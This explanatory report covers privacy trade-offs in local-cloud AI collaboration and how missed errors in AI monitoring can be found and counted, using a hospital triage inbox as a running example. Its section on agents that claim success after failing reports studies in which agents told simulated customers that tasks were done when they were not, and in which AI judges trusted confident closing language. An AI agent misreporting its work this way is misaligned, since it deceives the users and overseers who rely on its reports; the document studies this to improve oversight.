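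The study can't show whether the disguise reduces accuracy, because every arrangement, including the one that sent everything openly, solved all the tasks. Harder tasks might have revealed a loss. It is also unclear whether a phone-sized model could construct such disguises reliably, because one of the three "local" models was GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI offers only as a cloud service.

PriCon works best for planning and calculation, where the structure of a problem matters more than its subject. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it works poorly for questions about a particular medication, because the answer depends on which medication it is.

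### Writing an answer jointly

A local and a cloud model can also write an answer together, one token at a time. The local model sees both the question and the private text, while the cloud model sees only the question. At each step, both predict the next token, and the system combines their predictions:

*p*(next token) = 0.3 × *p*(cloud model) + 0.7 × *p*(local model)

Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding*, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions adapted from medical exams. In one, the cloud model receives a question about which drug would help a man live longer, and only the local model receives the information that he is 70 and has severe heart failure. With models of 72 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, the better model alone answered 44.5% of questions correctly, and the two writing jointly answered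 59.6% correctly. A second pair gained 16 points.

This 15-point gain doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by protecting privacy. Both models were at a disadvantage when working alone, because the cloud model lacked the patient's details and the local model was small. The comparison doesn't include a cloud model that sees everything, so we can't tell from it how much of the loss joint writing recovers.

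The private text never leaves the device, but the local model's predictions reveal a good deal about it. Zhang and colleagues found that 56.6% of the tokens in the key private details appeared among the 100 most likely next tokens that the local model sent at each step. The cloud model could use these lists to reconstruct a text containing 41.1% of the words in the private passage.

They then tried a defence called CoVEIL, which weighs the usefulness of each signal against what it might reveal. Its results depended on where the system combined the predictions:

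| | Leakage without defence | Accuracy without defence | Leakage with defence | Accuracy with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud combines them, lightest setting | 56.6% | 59.6% | 13.7% | 59.4% |
| The device combines them, mild setting | 43.0% | 59.3% | 40.5% | 56.3% |
| The device combines them, strongest setting | 43.0% | 59.3% | 25.6% | 20.2% |

When the cloud combines the predictions, the device can withhold most of its own. On its lightest setting, CoVEIL sends only the local model's probability for the token that would be chosen anyway. On a stronger setting, it sends nothing at 83% of steps, and the chosen token still usually stays the same.

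When the device combines the predictions, it has to send the cloud the token it chose, because the cloud model needs the text so far to predict what comes next. CoVEIL can therefore hide a revealing token only by choosing a different one, and the replacement becomes part of the answer. On the strongest setting, the chosen token ranked about 48th on average among the candidates. The resulting accuracy was 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing on questions with four options.

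But the first design probably leaks more than 13.7%. In both designs, the cloud model receives the finished text, and its predictions from that text can contain private words. Zhang and colleagues count those predictions as leakage only in the second design. If they also counted them in the first, the figure might be closer to 43%. Some of that 43% may be harmless, because it includes words that the cloud model could have predicted from the public question alone.

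### Phone agents that switch to the cloud

A phone agent can start a task with a model on the device and switch to a cloud model if the local one does poorly. OpenPhone estimates how hard the task is and decides how soon and how often to check the local model. If the local model repeats itself, strays from the expected path or chooses poor actions, the cloud model takes over and finishes the task.

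With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the cloud model, this raised the success rate from 15.2% to 47.1%, compared with 56.5% for Gemini alone. But across the cloud models that Jiang and Huang tried, the cloud still carried out about 65% of the steps, and cloud calls fell by only about 10%. The local model was too weak to take over much of the work, and checking on it required extra calls.

OpenPhone's design saves some money but offers little privacy. None of its three reasons for switching from the phone's model to the cloud model concerns what is on the screen. After the switch, the cloud model receives a screenshot at every step, along with summaries of what the phone did earlier. So if a task starts on the phone with a bank statement, the statement could still end up in the cloud.

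MAI-UI's local model operates the phone and monitors progress, and the system decides whether to use the cloud based on how sensitive the data is and how the task is going. Zhou and colleagues report that this improves the local model's performance by 33% and cuts cloud calls by more than 40%. If the 33% is a relative gain on the 2-billion-parameter model's 49.1% completion rate, the local and cloud models together would complete about 65% of tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model completes 70.7% without the cloud.

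If a rule keeps data from sensitive screens on the phone, the weaker on-device model has to handle those screens. Such a rule is most likely to apply to screens showing passwords, payments and medical records, where a wrong tap can do more harm than usual.

### What this means for the hospital

The simplest way for the hospital to avoid its five extra misses a week would be to run a larger model on a server it owns, since no message would have to leave the hospital.

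If that fails, most of the methods for limiting what the cloud receives don't fit the task. A patient's message is already short, so a cloud model can't do much by planning subtasks. PriCon can't disguise chest pain as a problem about computer chips, because the answer depends on medical knowledge of chest pain. Joint writing wouldn't help either, because the cloud model would receive only the question "Is this message urgent?", while the exam questions gave it a list of possible answers to reason about.

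That leaves masking or rewriting. Suppose the small model masks names, addresses and other identifying details at $0.001 a message, and the cloud model then reads the masked text with its usual 297 false alarms. At $1,000 a miss, the weekly costs would be:

| Arrangement | Urgent messages caught | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 92 | $9,000 |
| Cloud model, masking removes no clues | 97 | $4,104 |
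| Cloud model, masking costs two catches | 95 | $6,104 |
| Cloud model, masking costs five catches | 92 | $9,104 |

The result depends on what the hospital masks. A patient's name rarely affects how urgent a message is, but an age or a date often does. A fever is more alarming in a three-week-old baby than in a three-year-old child, and bleeding matters more if the patient had an operation a few days ago. The hospital could preserve some of these clues by replacing a date with "three days ago" or a date of birth with an age in weeks. But the more of these details it keeps, the easier it is to identify the patient.

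Masking would also miss some identifying details. At its middle level of protection, PAAC leaked 5.6% of private items in both customer-service tests. If each message contained three such items and the hospital's masking had the same failure rate, about 1,600 of the 10,000 weekly messages would reach the cloud with at least one item exposed. Sending only the 1,000 most doubtful messages would reduce that to about 160. A hospital that weighs exposure against the benefits might accept this, but one whose contract forbids sending out any identifiable message could not.

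The hospital can test part of this without sending anything out, by running the small model on the original and masked versions of a week's 100 urgent messages, which would cost 20 cents. If the model caught 92 of the originals but only 80 of the masked versions, the masking would be removing clues. If it caught 92 of both, the hospital still wouldn't know whether the cloud model's five extra catches depended on details that the small model didn't use. To find out, it would have to run the cloud model on real urgent messages, using either messages from patients who had agreed to it or messages that staff had masked by hand.

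## Why errors in monitoring tasks go unnoticed

To test masking on a week's 100 urgent messages, the hospital has to know which messages were urgent, and it can't identify them all through its ordinary work. Nurses promptly read only the flagged messages, so they see every false alarm but learn of a miss only if a patient complains or is harmed and somebody traces the delay back to the message.

Suppose the hospital learns of only one of the eight urgent messages the model missed. As far as it can tell, the model caught 92 of 93, a sensitivity of about 99%. The true sensitivity is 92%, but nothing in the hospital's records shows that the 99% figure is wrong.

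Errors are most likely to go unnoticed among the items people rarely read, which are sometimes the flagged ones. People see the junk mail that a spam filter misses, but they seldom open the folder that holds the genuine letters it wrongly flagged. Some misses come to light without any checking. If a bank's software fails to flag a stolen card, the customer will usually notice the missing money. But if a model wrongly puts a patient's message in the ordinary queue, the patient can't tell that it did.

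### Tuning a system against the errors people see

Nurses who spend much of the day on false alarms will ask for fewer of them. Suppose engineers respond by making the small model slower to flag a message, with these weekly results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 495 | 250 |
| Share of flagged messages that are urgent | 16% | 26% |
| Misses that staff hear about, if one in eight comes to light | 1 | 1.75 |
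| All misses | 8 | 14 |

The change saves $490 a week in nurses' time, but the model misses six additional urgent messages a week, so the hospital is worse off if a miss costs more than about $82. The change still looks like a success because the misses that staff know about rise by less than one a week, which they would probably attribute to chance.

Retraining can make the problem permanent. If engineers use the nurses' decisions as training examples, they have reliable labels only for flagged messages. The easiest way to label the rest is to assume the model was right about them. If they do that, the eight missed emergencies enter the training data as examples of non-urgent messages, and the next version learns to miss similar ones.

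Much the same selection affects ordinary software faults. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes faults in the software that passes requests between applications and model providers. In one case, two processes handling the same conversation overwrote each other's changes, so parts of the conversation disappeared before the model saw them. Every request still returned a success code. The developers noticed only because they were separately measuring how consistently the model behaved over a long conversation. Pandey and Singh argue that silent failures persist because monitoring catches only the loud ones, which then get fixed. Their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, so it illustrates the mechanism but can't show how common it is.

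### How often agents claim success after failing

An agent that wrongly reports a task as finished gives people the same false impression as a model that fails to flag a message it should have flagged, and researchers have measured the agent's error on a larger scale. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, in which agents from eight model families dealt with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The benchmark's software determines whether a run succeeded by comparing the final records with the correct ones, regardless of what the agent told the customer.

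The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those (36%) they claimed success. An agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. In another 44% of failures, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish or handed the customer to a person, and the rest were ambiguous. Advani sorted the closing messages by searching for typical phrases, and this sorting matched manual labels for 91.5% of the 200 messages checked.

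An operator would see these errors among a much larger number of real successes. If all 8,146 successful runs also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all claims of success were false.

Agents reported between 13% (GPT-5.2) and 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) of their failures as successes. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it acts, but when it falsely reported success, it tended to argue in its reasoning that the action had worked, without checking whether it had.

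Independent checking seems to make false claims of success much less common. In the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, agents claimed success in 45% and 47% of failures. In the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome, the share was 3%. That is only 15 cases from one kind of task, and Advani doesn't claim that the checking caused the difference. But the explanation is plausible, because an agent can't easily end a conversation by claiming a repair if the customer replies that the phone still doesn't work.

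The second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents write code to carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and the like. Agents reported success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%). This figure can't be generalized to all agents, because it leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent reported nothing and two agent designs that reported success whenever they finished. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

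### Kinds of defect that a model hardly ever flags

Misses can also cluster in the cases that require the most judgement. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 review 13 engineering requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Three members of the research team had already agreed on the defects in each requirement. In the median of 100 runs, the model missed 67% of the defects and wrongly flagged 11% of the places that had no defect. Its accuracy was 74%, the same as if it had flagged nothing.

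| What was wrong with the requirement | Median miss rate | Median false-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| It wasn't necessary | 100% | 17% |
| It didn't match the need behind it | 89% | 0% |
| It was ambiguous | 50% | 33% |
| It broke the standard style | 50% | 67% |
| It was incomplete | 50% | 9% |
| It combined several requirements | 50% | 18% |
| It had the wrong level of detail | 50% | 0% |

An engineer who read only the flags from a typical run would see about 20, roughly half of them wrong, and might well conclude that the model was too fussy. The list wouldn't include the 20 or so defects the model missed. The second row is the most worrying. The model almost never commented on whether a requirement matched the need behind it, so it raised no false alarms that might have led someone to look more closely at how it handled that criterion.

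The published rates imply that the test set contained only 30 defects, including nine mismatches with the need and one unnecessary requirement. The 100% miss rate for unnecessary requirements therefore means that the model missed the same defect 100 times. This suggests that running the model again wouldn't help, but it is weak evidence about unnecessary requirements in general.

Choosing a different model didn't solve the problem. GPT-5 did best of the ten models that Shefa and colleagues tested, but it missed 53% of the defects and wrongly flagged 24% of the places without defects. The later GPT-5.5 missed 70% of the defects. All the models worked from a plain prompt without examples, so a team that adapted one to the task might get better results.

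### What public incidents can show

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classed 19 of 36 public incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert went off and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The incidents came from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, companies' own accounts and the press.

An organisation can't use Bajaj's collection of incidents to estimate what share of its own errors will be silent. An incident generally has to do serious harm before it reaches a court or a regulator, and an error that nobody discovered can't be in the collection. Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of evaluation, a category Bajaj defines as silent. Without that category, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj alone judged which incidents were silent, and a second rater checked only the type of failure for 20 incidents.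 One source is the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was conventional accounting software rather than AI.

Bajaj also proposes a "failure budget", a limit on failures per 1,000 requests in which a critical failure counts as three. For medical triage the limit is one. Leaving false alarms aside, the hospital's eight misses in 10,000 messages, each counted as three, come to 2.4 per 1,000, well over the limit. If the staff knew of only one miss, they would record 0.3, and the system would count as healthy under the scheme. A limit on errors gives false reassurance if the organisation counts only the errors it happens to find.

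### Why a second model may not notice

The hospital could have another model judge the first one's work, which is much cheaper than having nurses read everything. Advani tested this on 295 of the τ²-bench runs, with five judge models and five wordings of the request. Each judge was scored on how often it rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 50%. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 64%, and only after Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving the judges a full specification of the task didn't help, as the best score was then 63%.

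The judges seem to have relied on how confident the agent sounded. They rated runs that ended in confident language as much more likely to be complete than runs where the agent admitted failure, whether or not the task had succeeded. This fits Kraishan's finding that agents often accept a plausible but wrong value from a faulty tool.

If staff could review only 10% of runs, the best judge's choices would include 13% of the false successes, while those of a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs would include 72%. The two were tested on different mixes of runs. The reported figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of the judge's test set and 7% of the classifier's. Correcting for that raises the judge's share only to about 16%, so the classifier still finds far more, but half of the runs it flagged were false alarms.

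The judges also scored badly on AppWorld, with a best result of 54%, but that test is much weaker evidence. Advani asked them whether the agent had completed its task, then measured how well their answers separated false successes from admitted failures. The agent had failed in both groups, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and had no reason to rate either group as more suspicious.

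All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a transcript can still look the same whether or not the refund went through. In the patient inbox, by contrast, any evidence of urgency is in the message itself, so a second model could catch some of the first one's misses, as long as the two don't misread the same messages.

### Why a rational worker may stop checking

If a person does the checking, the result depends on how many errors that person detects. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, pass on an AI's answer unread, or check the answer and redo the task after finding an error. When the AI does the task, the chance that the final result is right is

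success rate = *a* + (1 − *a*) × φ × *w*

If a worker is right 75% of the time alone and an AI is right 65% of the time, using the AI's answers without checking them gives a success rate of 65%. If the worker detects half the AI's errors and redoes those tasks, the success rate is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 78%. The worker has to detect at least 38% of the errors to do as well as by working alone.

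The formula slightly overstates the benefit of checking, because it leaves out cases where the worker replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

Checking also takes effort, and the worker may have less at stake than the employer. With the default values in the paper, a right result instead of a wrong one is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Suppose that doing the task by hand costs the worker 2.5 units of effort, while a check that detects half the errors costs 2. The value of each option, after subtracting effort, is then:

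| | Success rate | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | 75% | 8.0 | 18.8 |
| Pass on the AI's answer unread | 65% | 9.1 | 16.9 |
| Check the AI's answer | 78% | 8.5 | 19.6 |

The worker does best by passing on the answer unread, which is the worst outcome for the employer. Even a worker who isn't lazy and knows exactly how often the AI is wrong would make this choice. If the burden of checking were below 1.4 units instead of 2, the same worker would check every answer. Huang and colleagues show that small differences in how well people can check may also abruptly change whether they delegate at all.

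A more accurate AI further weakens the worker's incentive to check. In this example, a check that detects half the errors is worth 1.4 units to the worker when the AI is right 65% of the time, but only 0.12 when it is right 97% of the time, because there are fewer errors to find.

The model also assumes that workers bear a loss whenever the result is wrong. In a monitoring task, they bear that loss only if someone discovers the miss and connects it with the person who should have caught it. If only one miss in eight is discovered, the worker's expected loss from a miss is about an eighth of what the model assumes, so the worker has much less reason to check.

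Huang and colleagues apply their formula to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. A case counted as right only if the answers on all 14 possible findings matched the experts'. The clinician got 44.7% of cases right alone and the AI got 36.8%. Together they got 39.5%, in about a third less time than the clinician took alone. The researchers infer from these figures that the clinician detected 9.3% of the AI's errors. They present this as an illustration, and it can't be much more, since the three success rates amount to 17, 14 and 15 cases. The clinician may also have noticed more of the AI's errors but overruled some of its right answers, in which case the formula would underestimate detection.

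### How well people catch errors in practice

People's own accounts are a poor guide to what they overlook. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users about 23 ways an agent can fail its user. Users thought the more severe failures were also harder to notice. When asked to recall a failure without prompting, only 36 described a specific one. Of those who read a description of an agent being too flattering, 81% said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. The survey collected users' opinions about noticing failures but didn't measure how often they noticed them, and only 14 to 17 people rated each failure.

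Experiments can directly measure how often people catch an AI's errors, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and even the very experienced only 46%. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard to rate without any suggestion.

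Errors are also harder to notice when they are rare. In a study published in 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%. The study suggests that people become less likely to recognise what they are looking for when they seldom find it.

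If the same happens with text, nurses who read the hospital's whole inbox, where one message in 100 is urgent, may miss a far larger share of the urgent messages than a test on a balanced set would suggest. If they missed 30%, they would do much worse than the small model. The effect could also make a better model's remaining errors harder for people to catch, because fewer of the messages it leaves unflagged are urgent (about one in 3,200 with the cloud model, compared with one in 1,200 with the small one).

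Even so, people and software can work well together on rare cases. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, with the software marking suspicious areas. In results from 2025, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and needed 44% fewer readings.

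The trial shows how well the whole arrangement worked, but not how often the radiologists caught the software's mistakes. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so no case was cleared on the software's low-risk rating alone. The researchers also followed the women for two years after screening to count the misses that came to light as cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next. In 2026 they reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

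## How missed errors can be found and counted

The MASAI trial counted misses by waiting two years to see which women developed cancer. An organisation can often get an estimate sooner by reading some of the cases nobody has read, planting cases with known answers, or comparing two independent searches. But each of these methods can give a reassuring result while many errors remain.

### Reading a random sample

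The hospital's small model leaves 9,413 messages unflagged each week, and 8 of them are urgent. In a random audit, software picks some of these unflagged messages at random and a nurse decides whether each was urgent. If she finds *x* urgent messages among the *n* she checks, the estimated number of misses that week is *x* × 9,413 ÷ *n*.

A small sample usually contains none of the misses. If the nurse reads 300 messages, the chance of finding none of the eight misses is about (1 − 300/9,413)⁸, or 77%. Finding none is also weak evidence that misses are rare, because by the 3/*n* rule it is compatible with as many as 94 misses a week. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the nurse would have to read about 2,900 messages, which would cost $5,800 at $2 each.

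The audit becomes more useful as results accumulate. Reading 300 messages a week for a year costs $31,200 and should turn up about 13 misses. That would put the number of messages the model misses each week between about 4 and 13, and its sensitivity between 87% and 96%. But these are averages for the year, so a fault that began in the last month would barely affect them.

The nurse will also overlook some urgent messages. If she recognises only 80% of those in her sample, the estimate will average 6.4 misses a week instead of 8. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) deals with this problem in factories, where inspectors miss some of the defects in the items they check. It points out that the estimate should be more precise if two inspectors check the same items and record which defects they both found.

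### Reading more of the doubtful cases

If the model scores each message for urgency, the nurse can spend more of her time on messages that scored just below the threshold for a flag. Suppose six of the eight misses are among the 1,000 unflagged messages with the highest scores. If she reads 150 of those 1,000, each miss she finds there counts as 1,000 ÷ 150, or about 6.7 misses. If she also reads 150 of the other 8,413, each miss she finds there counts as about 56. This weighting keeps the estimate right on average, even though she reads a much larger share of one group than of the other.

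| How the nurse divides 300 readings a week | Chance of finding at least one miss in a week | Typical error in a year's estimate, when the truth is 8 a week |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 23% | 2.2 |
| 150 doubtful, 150 others | 64% | 1.7 |
| 240 doubtful, 60 others | 81% | 2.4 |

The last plan finds the most misses but gives the worst estimate of their total, because a single miss found among the other messages would count as 140 in that estimate. A hospital that wants examples to learn from should read mostly doubtful messages, while one that wants a good estimate should divide its readings more evenly between the two groups.

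Both plans depend on the model being unsure when it is wrong. If the model had confidently called all eight missed messages non-urgent, the last plan would find one in only about 6% of weeks, compared with 23% for random reading.

### Planting cases with known answers

With seeded cases, the hospital doesn't have to search for rare misses, because it already knows which of these cases are urgent. Staff add invented or adapted messages to the live stream and record which ones the model flags. If the small model catches 92 of 100 urgent seeds, its sensitivity on similar messages is between about 85% and 96%.

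Running 100 seeds through the model costs ten cents, and having nurses read the 92 it flags costs about $184. To get an equally precise estimate from a week of real messages, nurses would have to read all 9,413 unflagged ones, which would cost about $18,800. Someone also has to prepare the seeds and make sure that nobody sends an ambulance in response to one.

Airports have used this method for years to test baggage screeners. Software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether the object was planted. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 of these planted images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The planting rate was 2.9%,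 which would add about 290 seeds a week to the hospital's inbox.

The researchers first asked how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. With about 100 images per screener, at least 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, provided the images were hard enough to keep the average hit rate below 90%. They recommend raising that 70% to at least 80%, and ideally above 90%, if somebody could lose a job or be forced to retrain because of their score. By their formula, reaching 90% would take about 390 images per screener.

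They then compared scores on planted images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. The scores predicted the results. An earlier study had found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another, so this much larger sample is useful evidence. It shows that screeners who catch more planted images also tend to catch more real items, but it doesn't establish that someone who catches 92% of planted images catches 92% of real items. The hospital needs to know the actual percentage.

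That percentage depends on whether the seeds resemble real cases. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found a visible flaw or an implausible scene in 34% of planted images. The share was 8% when the item was inside a bag and 65% when it was on loose items in a tray. The less realistic images also tended to show the item in a position that made it easier to recognise, so unrealistic seeds could make screeners look better than they are.

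Text seeds can have the same fault. Seeds scripted by physicians would have overstated Claude Opus 4.7's sensitivity to real patients' hazards nearly threefold. Old urgent messages from real patients would be better, but the model flagged most of the ones the hospital knows about. If staff use those as seeds, the model will catch nearly all of them again. The hospital should draw its seeds from a period when nurses read the whole inbox, and add every miss found later.

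### Comparing two independent readers

Two people who search the same material can estimate how many items neither of them found. The method was first used in 1896 to count fish migrating into a Danish fjord. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) applies it to people looking for relevant papers.

Suppose reader A finds 80 urgent messages, reader B finds 75, and 60 are on both lists. A found 60 of B's 75, or 80%. If B's messages are a fair sample of all the urgent ones, A found 80% of the total as well, so the total is 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. In general:

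total ≈ A × B ÷ both

missed by both ≈ (A − both) × (B − both) ÷ both

The readers found 95 different messages between them (80 + 75 − 60), so they both missed about five. Webster and Kemp also derive a more exact version, which gives 5.8 missed messages with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) of 3.2.

The calculation assumes that every urgent message is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that both readers recognise the usual emergencies and overlook the same unusual ones, so that 70 messages are on both lists. The estimated total is then 80 × 75 ÷ 70, or about 86. The readers have found 85 messages between them, so they appear to have missed one, but if there are really 100 urgent messages, they have missed 15. The more exact version also gives one missed message, with a standard deviation of 1.1, which makes the wrong estimate look precise.

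Having two nurses read the whole inbox would cost the hospital about $40,000 a week. The two models could do it for $510, plus the nurses' time to confirm which flagged messages are urgent, but this works only if the models make different mistakes.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models choose the same wrong answers far more often than chance would explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions. On one question set, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

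Buying models from two suppliers is therefore a weak safeguard. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Shared errors also limit how accurate a majority vote can be. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered questions about Colombian law incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't show which one.

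Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how much a panel is worth with a formula from survey statistics:

effective number of votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

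Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. The correlation could be lower for messages that any nurse would call urgent.

Using a different kind of model doesn't seem to prevent shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models judging other models' answers provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Differences in model family, prompt style or training run did not remove the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a separate type of judging software from two vendors. Language models repeated nearly all of one product's confident errors, though disagreement among the human raters may explain some of the overlap.

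At Kohli's average correlation, the hospital's two models would both miss about two urgent messages a week. If their errors were independent, they would both miss one about every four weeks. With 92 and 97 messages found and 91 in common, the two-reader formula would give an estimate of only one every 15 weeks. A nurse would probably be a better second reader than another model, although she may find the same vague messages difficult.

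### Waiting for later outcomes

Evidence that doesn't depend on reading the message is more likely to reveal a shared blind spot. In breast screening, the comparable evidence comes from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening is due.

MASAI used them to test whether AI could safely reduce the number of readings by radiologists. The women joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, only mammograms with the highest risk score, 10 out of 10, went to a second radiologist.

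The researchers tested whether the interval cancer rate with AI was at most 20% higher than without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal, but it didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

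| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity was unlikely to be due to chance. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. It was higher in the AI group mainly because screening found more cancers, which could be misleading if the extra cancers would never have caused symptoms. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

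An interval cancer may have been missed at screening or may have grown afterwards, so radiologists go back to the earlier image to find out which. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists reread the earlier mammograms of 429 women and agreed on whether each was truly clear, showed minimal signs, or showed a cancer that the first readers had missed.

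*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) found visible signs of cancer on only 37 of 119 earlier mammograms from a Swiss programme. Counting all 119 cases as misses would have more than tripled the number of misses. If the same proportion were visible in MASAI, which is uncertain, and only those cancers counted as misses, sensitivity would be about 93% with AI and 90% without it.

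Later outcomes can also change how a new version of a model is judged. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of mammography software on Norwegian images. The newer one gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which had escaped detection at screening, the share was about 45% with both versions. A test using only the cancers found at screening would have shown a clear improvement but not the lack of progress on interval cancers.

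This evidence takes years to collect and requires many participants. The interval cancer results from MASAI came out almost five years after the trial began, and they are based on about 175 cases among nearly 106,000 women.

The hospital would get results much sooner, because an urgent message usually has consequences within days. It could list every patient whose message went unflagged and who reached an emergency department within 72 hours, then have a nurse reread the messages. If there were 60 such patients a week, this would cost $120. The list would include people who came in for unrelated reasons, and it would omit those who recovered at home or went to another hospital. The number of misses found would therefore be a minimum, but a sudden rise in it would be a strong reason to investigate.

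### Correcting a model's judgements

A model can judge far more work than people can, and a small sample that people have labelled can correct for the judge's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from disease testing:

true share of good answers = (share the judge passes + *b* − 1) ÷ (*g* + *b* − 1)

Here *g* is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and *b* is the share of bad answers that it rejects. Suppose the hospital wants to know how many of the model's draft replies are acceptable:

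1. Nurses label 100 good drafts and 100 bad ones.
2. The judge assesses the same drafts. It passes 90 of the good ones and rejects 70 of the bad ones, so *g* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.7.
3. The judge then assesses 5,000 new drafts and passes 60% of them.
4. The corrected share is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 50%.

The raw score is 10 points too high because the judge passes 30% of bad drafts. If the judge had passed 84% of all drafts, the corrected share of good drafts would be 90%, so the raw score would be too low. This judge's raw score is too high when fewer than 75% of the drafts are good, and too low above that.

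The size of the labelled sample limits the estimate's precision. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the 95% interval to under 10 percentage points, but that example has a true share close to zero, which is easy to estimate. With the hospital's 60% pass rate, their formula gives an interval about 18 points wide, however many drafts the judge reads. They recommend starting with about ten labels of each kind, then adding more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

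The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting the formula's denominator, *g* + *b* − 1, as a measure of the judge's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When a model from Mistral judged answers to biology questions, this figure was 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. In the second case, the correction turned a one-point error in the raw score into an error of about 11 points.

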